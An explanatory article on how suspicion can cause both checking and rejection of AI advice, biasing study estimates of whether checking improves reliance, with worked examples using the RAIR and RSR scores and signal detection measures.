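# Reverse causation in studies of checking effort and reliance on AI

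## Checking effort, the two reliance scores, and the causal question

People can check an AI system's answer before acting on it by opening a source, running a web search, or rereading the material behind the answer. Researchers in human-AI interaction want to know whether checking helps people accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. Studies that let people choose when to check are subject to *reverse causation*, in which an inclination to reject the advice leads people to check it, rather than the other way around. Checking and good decisions can then occur on the same questions even if checking did nothing to improve the decisions.

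*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment with 199 people in which a chatbot gave a wrong answer on a random half of the trials. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer is Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. A person might first write down Colombia, then see the chatbot's answer, open a web page that counts plant species by country, and submit Colombia. The record of the trial would be the same whether the page settled the answer or the person doubted Venezuela at once and, because of that doubt, both opened the page and stayed with Colombia.

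### The sequence of a trial

A trial of this kind has four steps: an initial answer, the AI's advice, an optional check, and a final answer. All but the check come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which adopted them from older research on human advisors. In its experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing the AI's verdict.

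*Checking effort* is how much a person does to test the AI's answer before deciding, measured as time, sources opened, searches made, or items of evidence inspected. *Suspicion* is the person's belief, formed before checking, that this particular AI answer may be wrong.

Many designs leave out the initial answer because it lengthens the task. Without it, when a correct final answer matches correct advice, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or the person already knew the answer. Yazan and colleagues put the chatbot's answer on the same page as the question, so they can report how often people agreed with it and how often they were right, but not how often it changed their minds.

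*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, 20 of which had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. The review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, so the share that collect an initial answer is probably lower in the wider field. Eight of the 22 report how often the final answer matches the AI's, and eight report how often people change their answer after the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

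### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues built two scores that do take account of it. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the trials where the initial answer was wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share on which the person switched to the AI's answer. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the trials where the initial answer was right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share on which the person kept the initial answer. In symbols, with one term for each trial *i*:

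$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{CA}_i}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{IA}_i}$$

CA (correct advice) equals 1 when the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and 0 otherwise. CAIR (correct AI reliance) equals 1 when CA equals 1 and the final answer is right. IA (incorrect advice) equals 1 when the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. CSR (correct self-reliance) equals 1 when IA equals 1 and the final answer is right.

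Here are twelve invented trials from one person who judges true-or-false claims.

| Trial | Initial answer | AI's answer | Sources opened | Final answer | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | 0 | right | RAIR |
| 2 | right | right | 0 | right | neither |
| 3 | right | wrong | 2 | right | RSR |
| 4 | wrong | right | 2 | wrong | RAIR |
| 5 | right | right | 0 | right | neither |
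| 6 | right | wrong | 0 | wrong | RSR |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | 0 | wrong | neither |
| 8 | right | wrong | 3 | right | RSR |
| 9 | wrong | right | 1 | wrong | RAIR |
| 10 | wrong | right | 0 | right | RAIR |
| 11 | right | wrong | 1 | right | RSR |
| 12 | wrong | right | 1 | right | RAIR |

In five trials (1, 4, 9, 10 and 12), the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The person switched to the advice in three of them, so RAIR is 3/5, or 0.60. In four trials (3, 6, 8 and 11), the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The person kept their answer in three of them, so RSR is 3/4, or 0.75.

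Trials 2, 5 and 7 count toward neither score because the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. If the person switches to an answer that neither had given, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this should be called "reliance". On questions with more than two options, the person and the AI can also give different wrong answers, and those trials don't count toward either score.

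Dropping these trials means that each person's scores depend on however many usable disagreements they happened to produce, and someone who agreed with the AI throughout has scores of 0/0. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) averages the scores person by person and enters 50% in such cases, as a value that stands for neither good nor bad reliance. This can still shift a group's averages. The control group of Schemmer and colleagues, which saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, averaged 29.6% on RAIR and 71.9% on RSR. Filling gaps with 50% in a group like that would raise the average RAIR and lower the average RSR.

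Neither score means much alone, because a person who rejects all advice gets an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and a person who accepts all advice gets the reverse. People show that they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice when they switch more often if the AI is right (RAIR) than if it is wrong (1 − RSR). In the twelve trials, these rates are 0.60 and 0.25.

The same arithmetic changes how the hotel-review results look. Schemmer and colleagues took the control group's high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong. But those people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, a difference well within the standard error of about 3 points on each score. They seem to have tended to keep their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. In the group that also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict, the rates were 38.9%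 and 30.6%, which looks more like telling right advice from wrong, although the rise in RAIR only just reached significance (p = 0.05). The gap between the two rates is a rough guide, because they come from different reviews and the ones people misjudge at first may be harder.

### Measuring checking effort

RAIR and RSR describe what people decided. Checking effort needs its own measure, and each of the usual ones has a blind spot.

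- Time between advice and final answer is cheap to record, but it also counts reading, hesitating and looking out of the window.
- Clicks on sources show that a page was open, not that anyone read it, and they miss people who get what they need from a preview. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), the hover rate on ChatGPT's references was about 22% and the click rate about 12%.
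- Searches show that a person went looking, but not what they found or whether they believed it.
- The share of relevant evidence inspected comes closest to the substance of a check. It requires a fixed set of documents that the experimenter has already sorted into relevant and irrelevant, and it misses whatever people look up elsewhere.
- Self-report reaches checks that no log can see, but people forget and flatter themselves.

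These measures can disagree within a single experiment. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, and showed some of them a diagram of the AI's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. People with the diagram clicked links on about 32% of trials, compared with 56% for people with no uncertainty information. Time per question did not differ significantly between the versions of the interface, presumably because people spent some of the time reading the diagram instead of the links. A study that recorded only time would have missed the drop in checking.

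In the same experiment, people reported more searches than the logs recorded. Those who saw no uncertainty information reported using an internet search on 48% of trials when the AI was right and 57% when it was wrong, but the experimenters logged a search on only 34% of trials. Some people may have searched outside the logged panel, and some may have reported searches they never made.

Logs also have gaps. Yazan and colleagues recorded visited pages with a browser extension, but participants could delete entries, and the researchers suspect that some people worked in a separate window to avoid being tracked. Survey questions about habits measure checking in a trial even less directly, because the answers can't be matched to a particular decision. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of respondents reported that they always verify a language model's output,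 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do. *Alignment Debt* (2025) asked people whether they verify and how many sources they consult.

None of these measures shows whether the check worked. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) ask researchers to record attempted and successful verification separately. In the plant question, for example, Yazan and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries ranks Venezuela above Colombia. A person who checked the chatbot's answer against that entry would have made the effort but found support for the wrong answer.

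### Three paths to the same record

Go back to the person who kept Colombia after opening a page. Three causal stories fit.

In one of them, checking changes the decision. The person was wavering and would have switched their answer to Venezuela if they hadn't seen the page, which showed more plant species in Colombia.

Under reverse causation, a decision that is already forming prompts the check. The person has almost settled on Colombia a second after Venezuela appears, and opens the page for reassurance. They would have submitted Colombia even if the page had failed to load.

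The remaining explanation is confounding. A *confounder* influences both checking and the final decision, and so links them even if neither affects the other. Here the confounder is suspicion. Venezuela strikes the person as odd, which makes checking a source seem worthwhile and, separately, makes their own answer seem safer. They are still undecided when they open the page, but what they read there doesn't determine their decision.

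Doubt does seem to prompt checks. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports that people went back to a short video after asking an AI about it in 15.7% of cases when the AI was deceptive, against 7.9% when it was helpful. That finding is compatible with all three explanations, since a check that begins in doubt may still change the decision. The paths can also combine in a single trial, where suspicion prompts the check and the evidence then settles the decision.

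Reverse causation and confounding are especially hard to tell apart. On a true-or-false claim, a person who suspects the AI is wrong also believes their own opposing answer is right, and can very easily become inclined to keep it. The suspicion and the inclination both form in the seconds before the first click, and logs don't record either one.

Asking people afterwards does not establish the order of events. Yazan and colleagues had participants rate, after each answer, how difficult the question was for the chatbot. High ratings went with visits to ordinary websites and, far more strongly, with rejecting the chatbot's answer. Suspicion driving both would produce this pattern, but because the rating came last, checking could also have raised it. A person who had just found a page that contradicted the chatbot had good reason to rate the question as hard for it.

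Few studies could examine this question. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies by what they examine. All 18 cover reliance, six cover verification, and two cover skepticism (their nearest term to suspicion), but none covers both verification and skepticism.

Four of the twelve trials count toward RSR. The person opened sources on three of these and kept the right answer each time; on the other, they opened none and gave up the right answer. Opening a source therefore matches a correct final answer on all four trials, but any of the three explanations could have produced that match, so the data alone can't show which is correct.

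### The causal question

A study of checking needs to establish whether a person's final answer on a given trial would have been different if they had checked more. This comparison changes only the checking and keeps the same person, question, initial answer and advice, along with any suspicion the person felt when the advice appeared.

Write $Y_i(c)$ for the result of trial *i* if the person puts in checking effort *c*, with 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of raising effort from $c$ to $c'$ on that trial is

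$$Y_i(c')-Y_i(c)$$

and only one of the two terms is ever visible, because the person checked as much as they did and no more. On trial 3 they opened two sources and finished right, so $Y_3(2)=1$. The table has no entry for $Y_3(0)$.

Those missing entries determine how much RSR depends on checking. If the person was right on trials 3, 8 and 11 only because of checking, they would have been wrong on all three without it, and RSR would fall from 0.75 to 0. If a leaning or a suspicion led to those answers instead, RSR would stay at 0.75 even without access to any source.

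The comparison has to say what "more" is, since one extra source and one extra minute are different treatments and may have different effects. It does have one convenient feature. The initial answer and the advice both come before the check, so checking on a trial cannot move that trial into or out of the denominator of either score. It can change only the numerator. (Earlier checks might still teach people something that alters their later initial answers.)

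Nobody can run the same trial on the same person both with and without a check, so a study can at best estimate the average effect of checking over many trials. To do so, it has to use the unchecked trials to estimate what would have happened on the checked trials without the check. If people check when they are suspicious, that estimate will be poor, because the unchecked trials are mostly those where they saw nothing to doubt.

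## How suspicion leads people to check

Checking takes effort, and it improves a decision only if the person would otherwise have decided wrongly. People therefore have good reason to check only the answers they doubt.

### What a check is worth

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who hands a task to an AI system and then decides how hard to check the result. Write $q$ for the chance that the AI is wrong and $s$ for the effort spent on checking. The net gain from checking is

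$$q\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w-C_w\big]\,\phi(s)-C_v(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the chance of catching an error if there is one, and $C_v(s)$ is the cost of the check. The bracket is the value of catching an error. It equals the chance $p_w$ that the worker gets the task right when redoing it, times the sum of the benefit $b$ of a right result and the loss $\ell$ from a wrong one, minus the cost $C_w$ of redoing it. Only the gain is multiplied by $q$, because the worker bears the cost of the check whether or not there is an error. When $q$ is close to zero, even an easy check isn't worth doing.

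Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a similar trade-off in minutes. Suppose a person who looks for an existing error for $V$ minutes finds it with probability $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing an error takes $R$ minutes, and an error that slips through costs $c$ minutes later on. If the person believes that the chance of an error is $\hat q$, the expected cost of checking, repairs and missed errors is

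$$V+\hat q\,\big[(1-e^{-V/\kappa})\,R+e^{-V/\kappa}\,c\big]$$

Another minute of checking costs one minute and saves $\hat q\,(c-R)\,e^{-V/\kappa}/\kappa$ minutes. The person should stop when the two are equal, which gives

$$V^*=\kappa\,\ln\frac{\hat q\,(c-R)}{\kappa}$$

or no checking at all if $\hat q$ is below $\kappa/(c-R)$. The table applies the formula with Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to repair it. The middle column uses Lijo's figure of ten hours for a missed error, and the last column a much cheaper mistake.

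| Believed chance that the AI is wrong | Best checking time if a missed error costs 10 hours | Best checking time if it costs 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0 min |
| 50% | 20.4 min | 5.5 min |

The exact number of minutes depends on the assumed search curve, but Lijo shows that for any such curve, the best checking time never falls as the believed chance of an error rises. This holds whether or not the belief is accurate. Lijo tested the model only on an AI system acting as the reviewer, so evidence that people behave this way must come from elsewhere.

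Both models also leave out the option of rejecting the AI's answer without checking it, which is open to anyone who has an initial answer. Suppose a person and the AI disagree about whether a claim is true or false. If the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is wrong, they can accept its answer and run a 10% risk of error, which a perfect check would remove. At 50%, the check would remove a 50% risk. At 90%, they can keep their own answer, and the risk is 10% again. So a check is most valuable when the two answers seem equally likely, and less valuable when the person is fairly sure that the AI is wrong.

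More suspicion therefore gives people more reason to check, but only up to a point. With an AI that is usually right, most doubts probably fall short of that point. People past it may still check for reassurance, like the person in the plant example who had already settled on Colombia.

### Confidence and information seeking

Psychologists have studied the link between doubt and search in simple visual tasks, where people have no prior opinions to defend. But people tend to be less confident on harder questions, so a correlation between low confidence and search might only reflect the question's difficulty.

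Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated confidence from difficulty. They asked people to judge whether a set of coloured shapes was on average more red or more blue. This is hard when the average is close to the midpoint, or when one set mixes very different colours. The researchers balanced the two kinds of set so that people were equally accurate on both, but they felt less sure about the mixed ones. The 20 participants asked for more information more often on the mixed sets, and 50 others did the same in a preregistered replication. Difficulty can't explain this result, though mixed colours might make people want a second look for some reason other than low confidence.

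*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) used brain recordings to examine whether doubt comes before the search for more information. Fifteen people gained 5 points for a right final answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and could give up 1 point to see an easier version of the shapes. On a quarter of the trials they did not have this option and rated their confidence instead. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings from those trials to tell high confidence from low, then applied it to the trials with a choice. Brain activity after the first judgment and before the request predicted whether people would choose to see the easier version, so the doubt was present before the search. But the sample was small, and mixing the colours did not significantly lower confidence this time, so the link with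 search is only a correlation.

A much larger experiment put a varying price on the search. Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020), in *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, asked 370 US adults, and then another 364, which of two boxes held more dots. After a first judgment, participants could pay 5 or 20 points for a clearer display before giving a final answer worth 100 points. They searched less when they were confident and when the price was high, and more when their first judgment was wrong. The researchers modelled each choice to search as

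$$P(\text{search})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[-(\beta_0+\beta_1\cdot\text{confidence}+\beta_2\cdot\text{cost})\big]}$$

where $\beta_0$ is a person's general willingness to search, $\beta_1$ is how strongly confidence affects the choice (usually a negative number), and $\beta_2$ does the same for cost. In a study of AI advice, reverse causation and confounding by suspicion come in through something like $\beta_1$. Checks that people make out of general willingness, or skip because of the price, don't depend on what they think of the particular answer.

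More dogmatic participants had a lower $\beta_0$ and a $\beta_1$ closer to zero, so they searched less overall and their searches followed their doubts less closely. Two people using the same interface can therefore check for different reasons, one out of suspicion and the other out of routine.

Searching also seems to have helped in this experiment. People were more accurate after a search even though they searched more often on trials where they had started out wrong. But the extra dots always favoured the right answer, which web pages don't always do.

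How much doubt people feel also depends on how much they think they know. In a medical diagnosis experiment reported in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), people who knew a little about a disease asked for more information 15 percentage points less often than people who knew nothing about it, and 22 points less often than people who knew more. The paper links this to overconfidence. A study may therefore record fewer checks if its participants have just read a short primer on the topic than if they know nothing about it.

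These experiments measure doubt about one's own judgment. With AI advice, people can doubt their own answer or the AI's, and a person who is unsure of their own may trust the AI more. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 200 people plan four events, with the option of asking an AI for advice. People were more likely to ask when they had low confidence in themselves and high confidence in the AI. Those who took the advice often missed a planning step that the experimenters had removed from the AI's text. Low self-confidence led people to consult the AI but didn't make them check its advice carefully. For a study of checking, the relevant doubt is about the answer the person is about to submit, whether it came from them or the AI.

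The same researchers randomly gave or withheld advice in a study of another 300 people. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, so confidence ratings taken at the end of a trial are partly a result of what happened during it.

### Searching when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues is closer to the case of interest because the AI had already answered and people could search the web before deciding. Four of the AI's eight answers were wrong. People who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning searched about 16% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Nobody had told participants which answers were wrong, so something about those answers must have prompted the extra searches. It may have been the scores, but a faulty argument may also look weaker when an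 interface lays it out in steps.

Some of the suspicion may have arisen during the checking. Several participants wrote that broken or irrelevant links had made them realise the AI was making things up. A failed check can therefore create the doubt that leads to the next one, and a total count of searches doesn't separate the checks that raised doubt from those that followed it.

People who saw no uncertainty information searched about equally often whether the answer was right or wrong, with no significant difference. This doesn't show that the display created the gap, because a significant difference in one group and none in another doesn't show that the groups differ. The main results report a significant difference between the groups for link use but not for searches. With only eight questions, a couple of unusual ones could also have a large influence on the results.

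The null result in the group without a display doesn't rule out reverse causation either. Comparing search rates for right and wrong answers can detect suspicion only if people doubt wrong answers more often than right ones. Someone might doubt both equally often, search whenever in doubt, and then reject the answer whatever the search turns up. Their search rate would be the same for right and wrong answers, but searching would be perfectly correlated with rejection.

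The display also reduced searching overall, from about 34% of trials to 25%, with no detectable change in accuracy (65.7% without it and 64.6% with it). Agreement with right answers hardly changed, at 83% without the display and 82% with it, and agreement with wrong answers was 52% in both cases. If the searches people skipped had been preventing many mistakes, accuracy should have fallen. Perhaps those searches had little effect, as one would expect if people had mostly made up their minds before searching. Or perhaps the diagram gave people what they would otherwise have looked up. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the display changed both the amount of searching and the information on the screen.

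The study also can't show where any individual decision started, because the researchers did not collect initial answers. In every group, participants were less confident in the AI for wrong answers, but they seem to have rated their confidence after they had the chance to check, so these ratings have the same weakness as the difficulty ratings in the plant experiment.

Some researchers instead infer suspicion from the final decision. Blanchard and colleagues found that researchers often try to change skepticism but measure only reliance, then infer from a change in reliance that skepticism changed. That inference is circular in studies of checking, because if rejection is the evidence of suspicion, researchers can't tell whether suspicion or checking led to the rejection.

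### Why time is a poor measure of checking

Recorded time includes hesitation as well as checking, and people hesitate longer when a choice is hard. Someone unsure whether to answer Colombia or Venezuela may therefore seem to have checked more than someone with no doubts, even if neither opened a page.

*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly it can mislead to infer how people think from how long they take. It argues that response time depends on how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. People take longest when two options seem equally good to them, and they choose faster as their preference for either one grows. Some psychologists had instead argued that fast choices are intuitive and slow ones deliberate.

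In one of their experiments, 25 people chose 70 times between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the strength of preference. People had chosen the selfish option 64% of the time and strongly preferred it on many trials, so the faster times don't show that selfishness is the intuitive response.

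An earlier study had found that people who decided quickly gave more to a shared pot. Krajbich and colleagues also showed that an experimenter can reproduce, remove, or reverse that pattern by changing how much each contribution pays back.

The same logic applies to AI advice. In the medical experiment without uncertainty displays, people agreed with the AI on 67% of trials, so rejecting its advice was less common and would probably be slower. In the hotel-review experiment, people in the control group mostly kept their own answers, so switching would probably be slower. A researcher who measured checking by time could then find that "effort" correlates with rejecting AI advice in the first study and with accepting it in the second, even if nobody in either study had checked anything.

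In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) accepted the criticism that a slow response doesn't show that a person deliberated, but defended the use of response times in experiments that create conflict on purpose. For example, Paul might come from a group made up almost entirely of nurses but be described in a way that suggests a doctor. People who answered "doctor" took about 5 seconds longer than on versions where the description matched the group. People who answered "nurse" also slowed down. Pennycook and colleagues argued that people notice the conflict and then start to think harder. They also cited studies in which people spent longer reasoning when their first answer felt less right.

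Both accounts agree that conflict makes people slower, and their disagreement about what happens in the extra seconds hardly matters for a study of checking. When the AI contradicts someone's initial answer, the person may take longer because they are torn, or because they noticed a problem and started to think about it. Either way, the doubt comes before the time that a researcher would record as checking effort. Clicks and searches also depend on suspicion, but they at least require the person to do more than hesitate.

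### Checking out of habit

People also check when they don't suspect a particular answer. In the medical experiment, some people distrusted AI in general and checked routinely. One who had seen no uncertainty information wrote, "I independently verified each AI answer with my own research."

Pyae (2026) argues in *Verification Without Distrust* that many regular users check what chatbots tell them without distrusting them. In a survey of 153 chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Across respondents, agreement with that statement was not detectably correlated with self-reported trust in chatbots (r = .01, 95% confidence interval −.15 to .17). If distrust made people check, we would expect those with less trust to report more checking.

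However, Pyae used only one question for trust ("I generally trust the chatbot's answers") and one for checking, and almost half of the respondents chose the midpoint on trust. Noise in single questions tends to pull correlations towards zero. Five people gave the same response to all ten scaled questions, which pushes the correlation up. Without them it was −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. A weak negative relationship is therefore quite possible. The sample was also mostly students, many in computing or engineering, who may have learned to check as part of their training.

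Suspicion could still lead people to check even if the true correlation were zero. The survey compares people by their general trust, while suspicion is about a particular answer. A person who trusts chatbots may still look up the one claim that seems odd. Many of the survey's respondents tied their doubts to particular kinds of failure, such as mathematical errors.

Other survey responses do support the idea that checking is routine. Asked what they always verify, 68% of respondents named factual content, 52% numbers and 48% work-related output. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubt about a type of content from doubt provoked by something in the answer itself, such as an implausible claim or a contradiction. Someone who looks up every number is following a rule and may have no particular doubt about the number on the screen. The type of content could still be a confounder, because the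 AI may make more mistakes with numbers and people may find numbers harder to judge. A researcher can see which questions involve numbers and compare those with one another, but has no similar label for the specific answers that raised doubt.

Higher stakes can also lead people to check when they are no more suspicious than before. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that whether people verify an answer seems to depend on how relevant it is and on the possible consequences of a mistake. The same 10% doubt can justify twelve minutes of checking if a mistake would waste ten hours, but none if it would waste forty minutes.

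### When the problem is large and when it is small

Reverse causation and confounding by suspicion should be worst where people choose freely whether to check and checking takes a lot of effort compared with what is at stake, because people then check only the answers they doubt most. Many online experiments probably fit this description, since participants earn little for a right answer and lose time whenever they open a source.

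When stakes are high, people have reason to check most answers, so whether they checked is weaker evidence of how suspicious they were. How long they checked can still be strong evidence. In the ten-hour column of the table, a 2% doubt and a 50% doubt both justify a check, but the 50% doubt justifies almost five times as many minutes.

The problem should also be larger when people have a reason to doubt a particular answer, such as knowledge of the subject, an uncertainty display, or an initial answer of their own that the AI contradicts. RAIR and RSR count only trials in which the AI contradicts the person's initial answer, and those are the trials where people have the most reason to be suspicious.

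Reverse causation should have little effect when people check for reasons unrelated to the answer in front of them. They may follow a fixed routine, the task may require a check, or a source may open quickly for one question and slowly for the next. However, someone who always checks provides no unchecked trials for comparison. In the terms of Schulz and colleagues' model, such checking depends mostly on general willingness and cost, and little on confidence.

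## What the problem does to RAIR and RSR

A person who suspects the AI is wrong is more likely to keep their own answer, whether or not the suspicion is correct. This raises RSR, which counts kept answers as successes, and lowers RAIR, which counts them as failures. If suspicion also makes people check, checked trials will have a higher RSR and a lower RAIR than unchecked trials even if checking has no effect.

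### An example in which checking has no effect

Take 1,000 invented trials that count toward RSR (initial answer right, AI wrong) and 1,000 that count toward RAIR (initial answer wrong, AI right). The questions are true-or-false, so people either keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. They behave as follows:

- They feel high suspicion on 60% of the trials where the AI is wrong and 30% of those where it is right. They can therefore sense errors to some extent.
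- They check on 80% of trials when suspicion is high and 20% when it is low.
- They keep their own answer on 70% of trials when suspicion is high and 30% when it is low, whether or not they have checked.

The last rule means that checking has no effect. If the experimenter removed every source, people would give exactly the same final answers.

The AI is wrong on 1,000 trials. Suspicion is high on 600 of them, and people check 480 of those. Suspicion is low on the other 400, and people check 80. Among the 560 checked trials, people keep their own answer on 336 of the 480 with high suspicion and 24 of the 80 with low suspicion, so RSR is 360/560, or 64%. Among the 440 unchecked trials, they keep it on 84 of the 120 with high suspicion and 96 of the 320 with low suspicion, so RSR is 180/440, or 41%.

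When the AI is right, suspicion is high on only 300 trials. People check 240 of these and 140 of the 700 trials with low suspicion. On the 380 checked trials, they keep their own wrong answer 210 times (168 with high suspicion and 42 with low) and switch 170 times, so RAIR is 170/380, or 45%. On the 620 unchecked trials, they also keep their answer 210 times but switch 410 times, so RAIR is 66%.

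| | Checked trials | Unchecked trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSR | 360/560 = 64% | 180/440 = 41% | +23 points |
| RAIR | 170/380 = 45% | 410/620 = 66% | −21 points |
| Accuracy on both kinds of trial | 530/940 = 56% | 590/1,060 = 56% | +1 point |

A researcher would be wrong to conclude from RSR alone that checking protects people from bad advice, or from RAIR alone that it discourages them from following good advice.

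The size of the false gap depends on two things. Write $h_1$ for the share of checked trials with high suspicion and $h_0$ for the same share among unchecked trials. Write $k_H$ and $k_L$ for the rates at which people keep their own answer under high and low suspicion. Checked and unchecked trials then differ in how often people keep their answer by

$$(h_1-h_0)\,(k_H-k_L)$$

When the AI is wrong, the gap is (0.857 − 0.273) × 0.40, or 23 points, which raises RSR. When the AI is right, it is (0.632 − 0.097) × 0.40, or 21 points, which lowers RAIR. The gap disappears if suspicion doesn't affect how often people check, or if it doesn't affect their decisions. It also shrinks quickly as checking becomes less selective. For example, if people checked on 60% of high-suspicion trials and 40% of low-suspicion ones, the differences would be only +8 points for RSR and −7 for RAIR.

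### When checking does help

Now suppose a check reveals the right answer 30% of the time, and the person then gives it. The rest of the time, the check reveals nothing useful and the person decides as before.

On the 560 checked trials where the AI is wrong, people would have given up a right answer 200 times if they hadn't checked. Checking prevents 60 of those mistakes, which raises RSR from 64% to 75%. On the 380 checked trials where the AI is right, people would have held on to a wrong answer 210 times if they hadn't checked. Checking prevents 63 of those mistakes, which raises RAIR from 45% to 61%.

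| | Checked trials, had nobody checked | Checked trials | Unchecked trials | True gain on checked trials | Checked minus unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSR | 64% | 75% | 41% | +11 points | +34 points |
| RAIR | 45% | 61% | 66% | +17 points | −5 points |

A real study could not observe the first column of percentages, so it would have to rely on the last column. That would make the benefit for RSR look three times as large as it is, and make checking look harmful for RAIR when it actually helps a lot. In each row, the last column is the true gain plus the false gap from the earlier example: 11 + 23 for RSR, and 17 − 21 for RAIR (−5 when calculated from unrounded figures). Collecting more trials would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias. The RAIR difference would be positive only if a check revealed the truth more than about 39% of the time.

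If an experimenter instead made people check on a random half of the trials, suspicion would be equally common on checked and unchecked trials. RSR would be about 14 points higher with checking, and RAIR about 13. These figures differ a little from the true gains in the table because they cover all trials, including those people would not have chosen to check.

### Reading the two scores together

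One simple diagnostic, based on these numbers, is to compare both scores on checked and unchecked trials. If RSR is higher and RAIR is lower on checked trials, people lean more towards their own answers on those trials. If RSR is lower and RAIR is higher, they lean more towards the AI. If both scores are higher, they are better at telling right advice from wrong.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe the same distinction with signal detection theory, a standard way to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. They apply it to trials where the person and the AI disagree. The "hit rate" is how often people accept right advice, which is RAIR, and the "false alarm rate" is how often they accept wrong advice, which is 1 − RSR. Two quantities follow:

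$$d'=z(\mathrm{RAIR})-z(1-\mathrm{RSR})\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(\mathrm{RAIR})+z(1-\mathrm{RSR})\big]$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher $d'$ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive $c$ means they tend to reject advice, right or wrong, and a negative $c$ means they tend to accept it.

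| Invented trials | RAIR | 1 − RSR | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 66% | 59% | 0.19 | −0.32 |
| Checked, no effect of checking | 45% | 36% | 0.23 | +0.25 |
| Checked, truth revealed 30% of the time | 61% | 25% | 0.96 | +0.19 |

When checking has no effect, nearly all of the difference between checked and unchecked trials is in $c$. When checking helps, $d'$ rises sharply as well. In both cases, RSR is higher and RAIR is lower on checked trials, so a researcher who looked only at the signs of these differences would miss the improvement.

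People often lean strongly towards their own answer, even before any effect of checking is considered. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake headlines. When the AI disagreed with them, people took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a $d'$ of only about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, so a reluctance to switch accounts for much of the high RSR, as in the control group of Schemmer and colleagues.

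### What accuracy can hide

In the zero-effect example, accuracy was almost the same on checked and unchecked trials, although people behaved very differently on them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that two interventions can look equally good on accuracy alone even when one makes people override the AI more and the other makes them override it less. In their example, an AI is right on seven of ten decisions. A person who overrides one wrong recommendation and follows the other nine gets eight right, and so does a person who overrides all three wrong recommendations and two of the right ones.

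Accuracy can also rise simply because people agree with the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Some people saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw what it concluded from the photos and from the specifications, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with only the verdict and 66.9% with the fullest display. But people with the fullest display followed the AI more often when it was right (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode it less often when it was wrong (35.4% against 43.8%). These rates cover all trials, because the experiment collected no initial answers. They are close to what we would see if people had agreed with the AI more often regardless of whether it was right, which raises accuracy when the AI is right three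 times out of four.

The model by Berger and colleagues shows why the AI's accuracy matters so much. If $p_H$ is the chance that the person's initial answer is right and $p_{AI}$ the chance that the AI is right, and their errors are independent, final accuracy is

$$p_H\,p_{AI}+p_H(1-p_{AI})\,\mathrm{RSR}+(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\mathrm{RAIR}$$

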